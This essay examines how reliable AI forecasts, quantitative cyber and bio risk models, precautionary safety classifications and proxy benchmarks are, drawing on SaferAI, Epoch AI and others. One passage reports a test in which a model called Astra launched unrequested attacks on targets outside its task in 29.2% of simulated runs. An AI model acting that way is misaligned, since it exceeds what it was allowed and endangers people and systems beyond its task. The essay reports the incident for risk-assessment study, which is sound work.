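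*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes very rapid progress towards AI that takes over its own development. Its authors have since graded it themselves, and Todd reports that they found events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. The scenario described the path they thought most likely, which was faster than their median expectation. In places it was still too slow. For example, it projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

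Some benchmark forecasts were too high as well. Respondents in Epoch AI's analysis expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but the best model scored 80.9%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. This was an easier prediction because output and employment change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. Anyone who expected a small economic effect because they thought AI would improve slowly was right about the effect but wrong about AI, which improved much faster than that.

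### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd says his early forecasts often fell halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 it wasn't clear which would continue. If the doubling time is seven months, the rise over 18 months is about sixfold, and if it is four months, the rise is about 23-fold. A forecast halfway between them in doublings is about 12-fold, which will be wrong by about a factor of two whichever trend holds.

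Choosing a middle estimate is still sensible for someone who can't tell which trend will hold, as long as the stated range gives both serious weight. The range in Cotra's January forecast therefore deserves more criticism than its median. She gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours, when a doubling every four months implied about 50.

Todd's other mistake was to read percentage scores as if each point were worth the same. A rise from 2% to 4%, he says, is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. That works for low scores but can't work for high ones, since nothing doubles from 60%. A more general version uses the odds of success,

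$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the score. Suppose a model scores 2% and the odds double every quarter. The next score is about 4%, and after two years it is 84%. Someone who saw the first gain of 2 points and added 2 more each quarter would have predicted 18%.

This can't explain the whole miss on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 19% in mid-2025 to about 40% at the end of the year. If it had kept gaining the same number of points each month, it would have reached roughly 70% by September 2026, or roughly 75% if the odds of a correct answer had kept growing by the same factor each month. The actual score was 94%, so progress on the test itself sped up.

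Forecasters sometimes also started from old numbers. The survey that Epoch AI analysed gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents who tripled the newer figure would still have reached only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year.

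One wrong input can throw off even a more elaborate model. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, and how soon developers would have it. Her median was in the early 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, compares her inputs with later data and finds that she was close on spending and the price of computing. But she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate is 200%. Partly for this reason, she projected that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. At her rate, reaching any given level of effective computing power takes about 1.85 times as long.

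She had based the efficiency figure mainly on one study of image recognition, and had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Neither the final date nor the essay's corrected date of around 2030 can be scored until such an AI exists. But the inputs could be checked within a few years, and the efficiency figure was wrong enough to move the forecast by decades.

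### Which misses get counted

By late 2026, it was much easier to find a forecast for 2030 that was too low than one that was too high. The median expert's forecast of 75% on FrontierMath proved too low as soon as a model scored above it. Murphy and colleagues also report forecasts that by 2030 AI will use 7% of US electricity and 15% of adults will use it for companionship daily. If those forecasts are too high, nobody can be certain until 2030. A list of failed forecasts compiled before then will therefore overrepresent those that were too low.

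Questions about the best score so far add to the imbalance. The record on a fixed set of problems can't fall, so a forecast of little change has far more room to be too low than too high. Question writers also prefer tests on which models still do badly, because a saturated test leaves nothing to predict. The forecast errors aren't independent, since one strong new model can beat the forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons in the same month.

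The survey analysed by Epoch AI avoids the timing problem because every question had the same deadline. Of its seven numerical forecasts, three were clearly too low, two were too high and two were nearly exact. This is more balanced than Todd's list, but the respondents were unusually bullish. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Timing also can't explain the errors in the 2022 tournament, where forecasters badly underestimated all four AI results.

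An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, covered a forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. If the tournament had included only benchmark questions, the same people would have looked consistently too cautious.

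Good forecasting questions about harm are hard to write. Benchmark scores are available within days of a new model's release, but a question about deaths from an engineered virus will resolve the same way every year if no such deaths occur, and so give almost no information. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term warnings to trust. Of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament, 38 had resolved, and accuracy on those had almost no correlation with how likely participants thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

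## Turning capability estimates into probabilities of harm and decisions

The surveys of biosecurity experts asked for the probability of a catastrophe as a single estimate. Another approach is to split the catastrophe into parts, estimate each part and multiply the estimates. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, and the research organisation SaferAI has adapted their approach to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to convert a test score into an estimate of damage per year.

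### From a test score to damage per year

The modellers first choose a scenario, which means an attacker, a target and a method. In SaferAI's most detailed example, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. They copy the company's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The expected damage per year is

$$R = N \times A \times P \times D$$

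where $N$ is the number of groups, $A$ is the number of attacks each group makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attack succeeds and $D$ is the damage from a successful one. An attacker has to complete every step, so $P$ is also a product:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Each $p$ is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attacker can try two independent ways of completing a step, with chances $a$ and $b$, the chance that at least one works is $1-(1-a)(1-b)$.

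The next task is to estimate the risk without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from crime reports, surveys of victims and an expert's review. The paper assumes that 10 groups each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, for a total of about $102 million of damage a year. It also estimates the chances of individual steps in an attack, for example 65% for spreading through the company's network and 80% for encrypting the files and defeating the backups.

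Nobody has good data on how often criminals succeed with AI, so the modellers use benchmark scores as indicators. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts answered questions such as how likely attackers would be to get into the network if they had a model that could solve every test task up to a given difficulty. For each answer, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed and revised their answers. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

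In the last step, a computer runs a simulation: it picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times gives the probability that the expected damage exceeds any given amount. The diagram that links scores, steps and damage is a Bayesian network. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide how much cyber risk is too much.

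### What went into the cyber models and what came out

The weakest step is converting a score to a capability level. The experts assumed that a model can solve every task up to a certain difficulty and nothing harder, but real models don't follow this pattern. Murray and colleagues ranked 47 tasks from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws, from easiest to hardest. The best system they knew of had solved five, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. They added these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and no others. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder tasks.

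The human experts had considered only five of the BountyBench tasks, so the modellers had to pick the hardest of those five that was no harder than the task ranked 14th. They picked one that the paper ranks 13th in one passage and 16th in a table. If the table is right, they should have picked a task ranked 3rd under their own rule, and the experts' estimate of what current AI adds would have been lower.

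The scores also went out of date quickly. For Cybench, the other benchmark, the modellers assumed that the best current model solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. By the end of 2025, the best score was 82%.

SaferAI had the resources to consult human experts for only one of its nine scenarios, which involved ransomware. For the other eight, it asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. The ransomware scenario has both sets of estimates, and there the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk calculated from the humans' estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues think the model's totals may be systematically too low. That is plausible, but it assumes the humans were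 closer to the truth, and nobody has checked either set of estimates against real attacks. One human expert's estimate with AI was a third of the estimate without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

Late-2025 AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, it lowered the damage. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Part of the fall, though, came from the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, the simulation computes the average from the lowest value $a$, the most likely value $m$ and the highest value $b$:

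$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 15, giving a weighted average of 4. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 2 but narrows the range to between 1 and 3, the average drops to 2. The language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the expected damage could fall even where the most likely value stayed the same.

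### How errors compound

Even without such mistakes, multiplying uncertain numbers produces a very uncertain result. Suppose an attack has three necessary steps and the experts can say only that each has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The product could be anywhere from $0.2^3 = 0.008$ to $0.8^3 = 0.512$, a 64-fold range, even though each estimate spans only a factor of four.

The extremes require all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If each probability is equally likely to be anywhere in its range and the errors are unrelated, 90% of the products fall between about 0.03 and 0.29, a ninefold range. If one mistake affects all three estimates, so that they are high together or low together, that range widens to 0.012 to 0.46, or nearly 40-fold. The average also rises, from 0.125 to 0.17. This is a good reason for the simulation to draw all its values from one expert at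 a time, since an expert who overrates attackers at one step probably overrates them at the next.

The real ranges are wider than in this example. With late-2025 AI, the language model's 90% ranges for ransomware were 18% to 93% for getting into the network, 10% to 92% for running malicious code there, and 18% to 95% for gaining administrator privileges. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.3%, and multiplying the high ends gives 81%.

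People who multiply probabilities often assume that the steps are independent, which can make the answer too low or too high. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three steps 80% of the time, while the rest pass each step 20% of the time. The average chance at each step is 50%, so assuming independence gives a 12.5% chance of passing all three. The true figure is 26%, the average of 51.2% for skilled attackers and 0.8% for the rest. It is higher because most attackers who pass the first step are skilled.

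Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose half of attackers use a loud method that gets them in 80% of the time but escapes notice only 20% of the time, and the others use a quiet method with the two figures reversed. Each step again averages 50%, so independence implies that 25% of attacks succeed, but the true figure is 16% for either method. Assuming independence also exaggerates the value of alternative routes. Two routes that each work half the time give an attacker a 75% chance of success if they are independent, but only 50% if the same defence blocks both.

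In principle, asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous ones solves this problem. In the first example, the right answers are 50%, 68% and 76%, which multiply to 26%. But an expert who pictures the same average attacker throughout will answer 50% at each step.

The method multiplies averages, so it doesn't account for the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and that 10 groups would attack in the first case and 30 in the second. If each group attacks once, the expected number of successes is 2.5, but multiplying the averages gives 2. If defenders respond to a high success rate by improving their security, multiplying the averages gives too high a number instead. SaferAI's risk models leave out this response and assume that attackers can get round an AI company's safeguards,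 so they may overestimate the damage.

Rare disasters are a reason to expect the estimate to be too low instead. If one successful attack in a thousand did $1 billion of damage, it would add $1 million to the average damage per successful attack, more than the entire baseline of $0.8 million. Experts who think about typical attacks will miss this. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates the total when damage is distributed this way, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

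They also point out that all these estimates depend on the same kind of test. If testers draw out too little of what a model can do, all the estimates will be too low, and adding more scenarios won't help. They expect the chance of this, once included in the calculation, to outweigh every other quantity. That seems right for hacking, given how much scores rose in AISI's tests with larger token budgets.

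### Whether a guessed number is better than none

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to presenting guesses as measurements. Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare. Astronomers can use both records and physics to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts. They argue that human extinction caused by AI has no comparable cases and no theory to draw on, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement.

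Ransomware, like car accidents and unlike extinction, has past cases against which an estimate can be checked. The baseline implies that each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. Scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people that SaferAI thinks carry out such attacks, this comes to about $600 million, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for all ransoms paid in 2024. The two figures agree reasonably well, but they check only part of the calculation. No past cases connect the ability to solve a BountyBench task with the chance of breaking into a company, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, which they made about extinction, also applies to the part of the estimate that concerns AI.

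SaferAI replies that decisions already depend on such judgements, and that people can't criticise assumptions nobody has written down. A company that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it has quantified that risk. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published its first systematic estimate of reactor accident probabilities, known as WASH-1400. Critics attacked it, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that most of the danger came from apparently minor faults rather than the large failures regulators had concentrated on, and faults of this kind led to the Three Mile Island accident that same year. The regulator still uses expert judgement to estimate risks at nuclear plants, as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

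The precedent of WASH-1400 supports only part of what SaferAI hopes to do. WASH-1400 was most useful for showing where accidents would start, and its critics had good reasons to distrust its totals. SaferAI likewise advises against basing decisions on its exact figures and considers the comparisons more useful. In its ransomware scenario, gaining administrator privileges is a bigger obstacle for attackers than spreading through the network, but with late-2025 AI, spreading becomes the bigger obstacle. A defender can use or dispute that finding without accepting any estimate of total damage.

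In a comment under SaferAI's post, a reader named Fabien argues that splitting the question into parts makes the answer worse. He would describe the AI model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year, because they would then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as attackers rushing into a profitable business. SaferAI answers that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. Fabien responds that if experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the modellers have hidden this disagreement by choosing a formula for them. SaferAI concedes that it doesn't know whether estimating the parts more accurately still makes the total more accurate once they are multiplied.

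Halstead and Righetti took roughly the direct approach in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025), asking experts about worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. The experts' median probability of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI that could help build a worm was widely available. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and these estimates are still guesses. If a direct estimate turns out to be wrong, it also can't show which assumption to correct.

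Neither approach has a track record yet. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* says that SaferAI hasn't compared its risk models with real incidents, though some of their predictions are specific enough to check. One model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that combine theft and encryption, enough for security firms to notice. SaferAI also wants to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps human attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) have already run a trial of this kind at RAND, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Such trials could show whether the experts convert scores into success rates correctly, but not how many criminals will attempt attacks.

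### When a low probability justifies a safeguard

A decision doesn't always need an accurate probability. Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful event, $L$ the loss if it happens, $C$ the cost of a safeguard and $e$ the share of the expected loss that the safeguard would avert. On average, the safeguard is worth having if

$$p \times e \times L > C$$

or, put another way, if $p$ is greater than $C/(eL)$. The table shows this minimum for a safeguard that costs $50 million and averts half the expected loss.

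| Loss if the event happens | Lowest probability that justifies the safeguard |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% |

The minimum probability of harm that justifies a safeguard is low when the potential loss is large, because leaving out a needed safeguard costs much more than adding an unneeded one. For example, a company wastes $50 million if it adds a safeguard it didn't need, but leaving out one that would have prevented half of a $10 billion loss costs $5 billion.

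Uncertainty matters when resolving it could change the decision. In the three-step example, the probability of a successful attack was somewhere between 0.8% and 51.2%. If the safeguard is worth having at any probability above 0.5%, it is worth having across the whole range, and the experts don't need to settle their disagreement. If the minimum probability that justifies the safeguard is 10%, better evidence could change the decision, because the range extends both below and above that minimum. Someone who had to decide at once would compare the minimum with the average probability, which was 12.5% if the errors were unrelated and 17% if they moved together.

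Narayanan and Kapoor's argument helps expose a weakness in the rule. If the loss is big enough, almost any guess at $p$ will justify almost any safeguard, and nobody can tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.001%. The cost of safeguards can be just as hard to estimate. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may also slow down vaccine research, so $C$ should include the small chance of delaying an important vaccine, just as $p$ includes the small chance of an epidemic.

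People also tend to overlook $e$. Suppose society values each life at $10 million, so an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a loss of $1 trillion. The biosecurity experts' forecast probability of such an epidemic in 2028 was 1.2 percentage points higher if AI matched a team of virologists, which adds $12 billion to the expected loss. Taken at face value, that increase in probability is 120 times the minimum in the table. But the estimate covers all AI models, and an attacker whom one company turns away can try another. If one company's safeguards averted only 1% of the added loss, they would be worth up to $120 million. If they averted 0.1%, they would be worth $12 million, and a company spending $50 million on them would be wasting most of it.

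### Acting because nobody can rule the danger out

Precautionary classifications make sense under this rule. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it only needed to believe that the chance of the model being over the threshold was high enough to justify them, even if that chance was below 50%. Anthropic could also remove the safeguards later, but it couldn't have undone an attack or recovered a stolen model.

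In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as "High" in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* quotes OpenAI's definition of the level as giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. SaferAI complains that companies can interpret such wording in different ways and revise it when it becomes inconvenient. The wording also makes the classification hard to refute. If a trial found that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, readers could disagree about whether that was meaningful.

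Within a month, OpenAI revised its assessment of one model's cybersecurity capability upward, from a precaution to a definite claim. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its first model at that level.

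The August pause looks sensible in hindsight, but one case is weak evidence of how well OpenAI makes such judgements. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

The September claim is easier to test. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy classifies a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, with OpenAI's filters switched off, an early version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is strong evidence that Astra can attack without instructions.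 Because the networks were simulated, it is weaker evidence about well-defended real systems. If outside testers gave Astra large budgets and many attempts against such systems and it kept failing, that would count against the classification.

A purely precautionary classification isn't a mistake just because the model is later found to be below the threshold. It is a mistake if the developer could have known at the time that $p \times e \times L$ was less than $C$. For example, the developer might have had a cheap test that would have ruled out the danger, or known that attackers could easily get round the safeguards.

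To show that a safeguard is no longer worth keeping, later evidence has to put an upper limit on what the model adds. Active Site's laboratory trial doesn't show that the safeguards for Opus 4 were unnecessary, even though its interval for the core tasks ended at 2.62 and Anthropic had called a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable. Anthropic set that limit for scores on written plans, and multiplying the number of people who can do the laboratory work by 2.6 could be far more dangerous than multiplying the quality of their plans by the same amount.

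The absence of attacks says even less, because safeguards that work remove the very evidence that would have justified them.

Evidence from many classifications would be more informative if developers attached a probability to each. Suppose a company treated 20 models as dangerous, each time giving a 20% chance that the model was over the threshold. Better tests of the same models, without their safeguards, should then show that about four were over it. If the judgements were independent and the 20% was right, the chance of finding none would be about 1%, so finding none would give the company good reason to think it had been overestimating the danger. If 12 turned out to be over the threshold, the company had been underestimating the danger, even though it had treated every model as dangerous.

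## Conditions under which early estimates are reliable

It would take years to compare a developer's stated probabilities with later tests, and people have to decide sooner than that how far to trust an estimate. An estimate from a proxy test deserves more trust if six conditions hold:

1. The proxy has predicted the outcome in data that nobody used to choose the proxy.
2. The model's performance has levelled off as its budget grows.
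3. The test is neither saturated nor so hard that almost everyone fails.
4. The people in the test resemble the likely attackers.
5. The forecast covers a short period compared with the data behind it.
6. Someone independent of the developer can see the outcome data.

An estimate that fails one of these may still be right, but it is hard to say how far off it could be.

### A proxy that has predicted the outcome

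SecureBio wants to find "correlates of uplift", test results that track how much a model helps people in the laboratory. The idea resembles correlates of protection in vaccine research, which are markers in the blood, such as antibodies, that were associated with protection in earlier trials. Vaccine researchers often measure these markers because they can't always wait to see who falls ill.

Researchers running a trial would record what participants asked the model and where its answers helped or misled them. They would match common successes and failures to test questions about the same step, and write new questions where none existed. In Active Site's trial, for example, models often gave wrong genetic sequences to people who were assembling DNA. A matching test would have a model work out the sequences from a novice's incomplete question. Researchers would also check whether the difference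 between two models' test scores matches the difference in the uplift they provide. SecureBio expects a validated test to cost about a tenth as much as a trial, so a few good trials could support frequent cheap testing. A reader commented under the post that this requires many assumptions, including about whether a better answer would have changed a participant's result.

In medicine, a measure that stands in for the outcome is called a surrogate, and correlating with the outcome isn't enough to make it a good one. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate strongly associated with patients' health, yet makes their health worse. According to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026), many drugs that received accelerated US approval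 based on a surrogate didn't get full approval after trials that measured clinical outcomes.

The stricter medical rule, usually credited to the statistician Ross Prentice, is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect. If $T$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome, then

$$\Pr(Y \mid S, T) = \Pr(Y \mid S)$$

A doctor who knows a patient's $S$ learns nothing more about the patient's prospects from knowing whether the patient had the treatment. For an AI test, this means two models with the same score must help people equally, however their developers achieved the score.

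A proxy can break this rule even when it correlates perfectly with the outcome. In an invented example, four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a quiz about laboratory methods, and 4%, 8%, 12% and 16% of the novices who use them complete a laboratory task. The success rate is always a fifth of the score, but the novices succeed because the better models are also better at diagnosing problems from photographs, which the quiz doesn't test.

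The developer then gives the model that scored 60 more training on textbooks. Its score rises to 95, which predicts a success rate of 19%, but the model is no better with photographs and the rate stays at 12%. The developer also tries to make the model that scored 80 safer by removing biology papers from its training data. Its score falls to 40, which predicts that the success rate will halve to 8%, but novices look up the missing facts online and 16% still succeed. The quiz-based estimate is now too high for the first model and too low for the second, and the low estimate could persuade the developer to drop safeguards it still needs.

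Training could even raise a model's score while making its users less successful. Its answers might become more complete but so long that reading them slows the work, as o1 users at Los Alamos complained.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, studies a similar problem for companies that want to change an AI product without a live experiment. They need to know whether, over many past changes, the effect on the test score predicted the effect on the outcome. Prentice's rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a quiz score fully explains who succeeds in each of two trials, but an extra point raises success in one and lowers it in the other. The rule holds within both trials, but the score is useless for predicting the result of a third. In the invented case, the developer had compared quiz scores with success only across finished models. A record of how earlier training changes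 had affected both would probably have exposed the problem.

Mixing different kinds of change can also create a false relationship. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which the score is unrelated to the outcome, so $R^2$, the share of variation in the outcome that the score accounts for, is zero in each. When the groups are combined, $R^2$ rises to 0.81 because one group is higher on both the score and the outcome. The same could happen if a study pooled models from 2024 and 2026. The newer models are better at almost everything, so nearly any test would correlate with uplift across the two years.

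Schultzberg's real example used 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and Schultzberg compared the differences in rating with the differences in clicks. The $R^2$ was 0.023, even after a correction for noise. The fitted rule allowed a headline change without a live experiment only if the rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline needed an experiment. The poor match isn't surprising, because clarity is different from appeal, but a developer who estimates laboratory success from a test of textbook knowledge may be making the same mistake.

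Validating a proxy test also takes a lot of data. In Schultzberg's simulations, a rule fitted to 100 past changes was meant to approve harmful changes no more than 5% of the time, but it missed that target in one case out of five. For biological uplift, there is only one large laboratory trial to validate proxy tests against.

### Validating proxies for dangerous tasks

Nobody can ethically measure success at making a biological weapon, so researchers have to validate a proxy on other tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task by features such as its complexity, the knowledge it requires and how easily others could detect it. Their example combines 18 features into an index of how similar two tasks are. A proxy would first have to predict performance on similar tasks, with an $R^2$ above 0.25 in data not used to fit the prediction. Researchers would extend it to less similar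 tasks, including the dangerous one, only if it met that threshold.

An $R^2$ of 0.25 is a low bar. The typical error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times what it would be if researchers guessed the average every time, so a proxy meets the bar by reducing the typical error by only 13%. The paper's appendix suggests a lower bar, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. That corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.06, or a 3% reduction in the typical error.

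The appendix also gives an example in which a biology proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the formula's parameters for illustration. With those parameters, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid, so the example can't support confidence in any actual test.

However, a good proxy might miss even a low bar because the trials are noisy. The $R^2$ that researchers observe is roughly

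$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \kappa_S\,\kappa_Y\,R^2_{\text{true}}$$

where $\kappa_S$ and $\kappa_Y$ are the shares of the variation in measured scores and outcomes that reflect real differences. The standard error of Active Site's estimate for a typical laboratory task was equivalent to a factor of about 1.4. If the true uplift of different models varies by about as much, $\kappa_Y$ is 0.5. A proxy with a true $R^2$ of 0.5 would then appear to have one of 0.25, even with perfectly measured scores.

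Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and reserving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. There is little data to fit such a formula, since only one of the nine entries in their table of published studies has public data. On a virus-reconstruction task, Anthropic's figures imply uplift of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A test unrelated to uplift has a one-in-six chance of ranking three models correctly. A researcher who tries ten such tests has an 84% chance of finding at least one that does, so a proxy has to predict data that nobody used to choose it.

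In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used short, cheap questions to predict models' scores on four expensive tests of AI agents. For each test, they selected 100 questions from about 60,000 candidates using the scores of 13 models, then predicted the score of a 14th. They repeated this with each model left out in turn. Their predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, ranging from 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified to 5.8 on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. At their prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, running all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while the 100 questions cost a few dollars.

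The errors would probably be larger for a new generation of models. Eleven of the 14 models had a close relative in the set, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Opus 4.6. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on future models resembling the ones used to fit it, and recommend updating the set periodically. Fitting the method to older models and predicting newer ones would be a harder test.

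PACE also illustrates the difference between a good predictor and a good surrogate. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software from written descriptions, but 63 of the 100 questions selected to predict its scores came from two sets of visual problems. Models that do well on these problems tend to be good at repairing software. Even so, training a model on visual puzzles might raise its predicted score without improving its repairs. PACE can make testing cheaper, but it predicts only other test scores, so it can't show that the target test predicts harm.

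### Budgets, ceilings and floors

Testers can check whether a score has levelled off by doubling the budget until the gain is too small to affect the decision. In the budget study by McFadyen and colleagues, scores levelled off on HealthBench but not on AISI's hacking puzzles.

Testers also have to try more than one set of tools. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench, where the task is to reproduce published research from its code and data. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks with one set of tools and 95% with another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with the first set. Someone who tested GPT-5.4 only with that set might have seen its score level off far below what it could do.

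High spending on a test doesn't prove that the model had a fair chance to show what it can do. In the App Store trial run by Kapoor and colleagues, about $975 of the $1,000 spent went to checking whether Apple had finished its review, and only $25 to developing the app.

The budget condition also applies to people, who may still be improving when a trial ends. Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' scores on Humanity's Last Exam at regular intervals, which is a simple way to check whether they were still improving.

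Near 0% or 100%, a score barely changes even when capability changes a lot. If a model's odds of success double, a score of 50% rises to 67%, but a score of 97% rises only to 98.5%. On the revised CORE-Bench, which has 39 tasks, that 1.5-point gain is less than one task. Active Site's laboratory trial had this problem at the low end of the scale, because so few people in either group finished.

Faults in a test also matter more when scores are near the ceiling. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in the original 45 CORE-Bench tasks, as well as 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, most of them hard to spot until agents improved. Testers can catch some of these faults by reading the records of both failed and successful attempts. SecureBio recommends running the same models on an old test and its harder replacement before the old one saturates, to keep an unbroken record.

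A saturated test can still identify a task worth studying with people. In a small randomised trial, Nadgir and colleagues had people reproduce results from 20 papers with or without an agent, and the agent cut the time by more than half. The true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit before the person finished.

How long a test remains useful depends partly on how well its authors protect it. BenchRisk, the scoring system in McGregor and colleagues' review of benchmarks, rates this as "longevity", alongside correctness, consistency, coverage and how easily users can understand the results. Each possible failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points when its authors take precautions that reduce either number:

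$$\text{points} = s_0 l_0 - s_1 l_1$$

Here $s$ is severity and $l$ is likelihood, with subscript 0 for values before the precautions and 1 for values after. Letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access lowers the likelihood to 0.3, which scores $0.8 - 0.24 = 0.56$ points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points and rescale the totals to run from 0 to 100. For longevity, 24 of the 26 benchmarks scored 28 or less, mainly because academic authors usually publish their questions so that others can repeat the work.

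BenchRisk is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. Five reviewers who separately scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark authors score their own work without providing evidence. Three of the benchmarks share an author with BenchRisk, including AILuminate, which had the highest average score. Even an accurate BenchRisk score would show only that a benchmark's authors had guarded against known failures, and the benchmark might still predict harm poorly.

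### The right people and a short forecast

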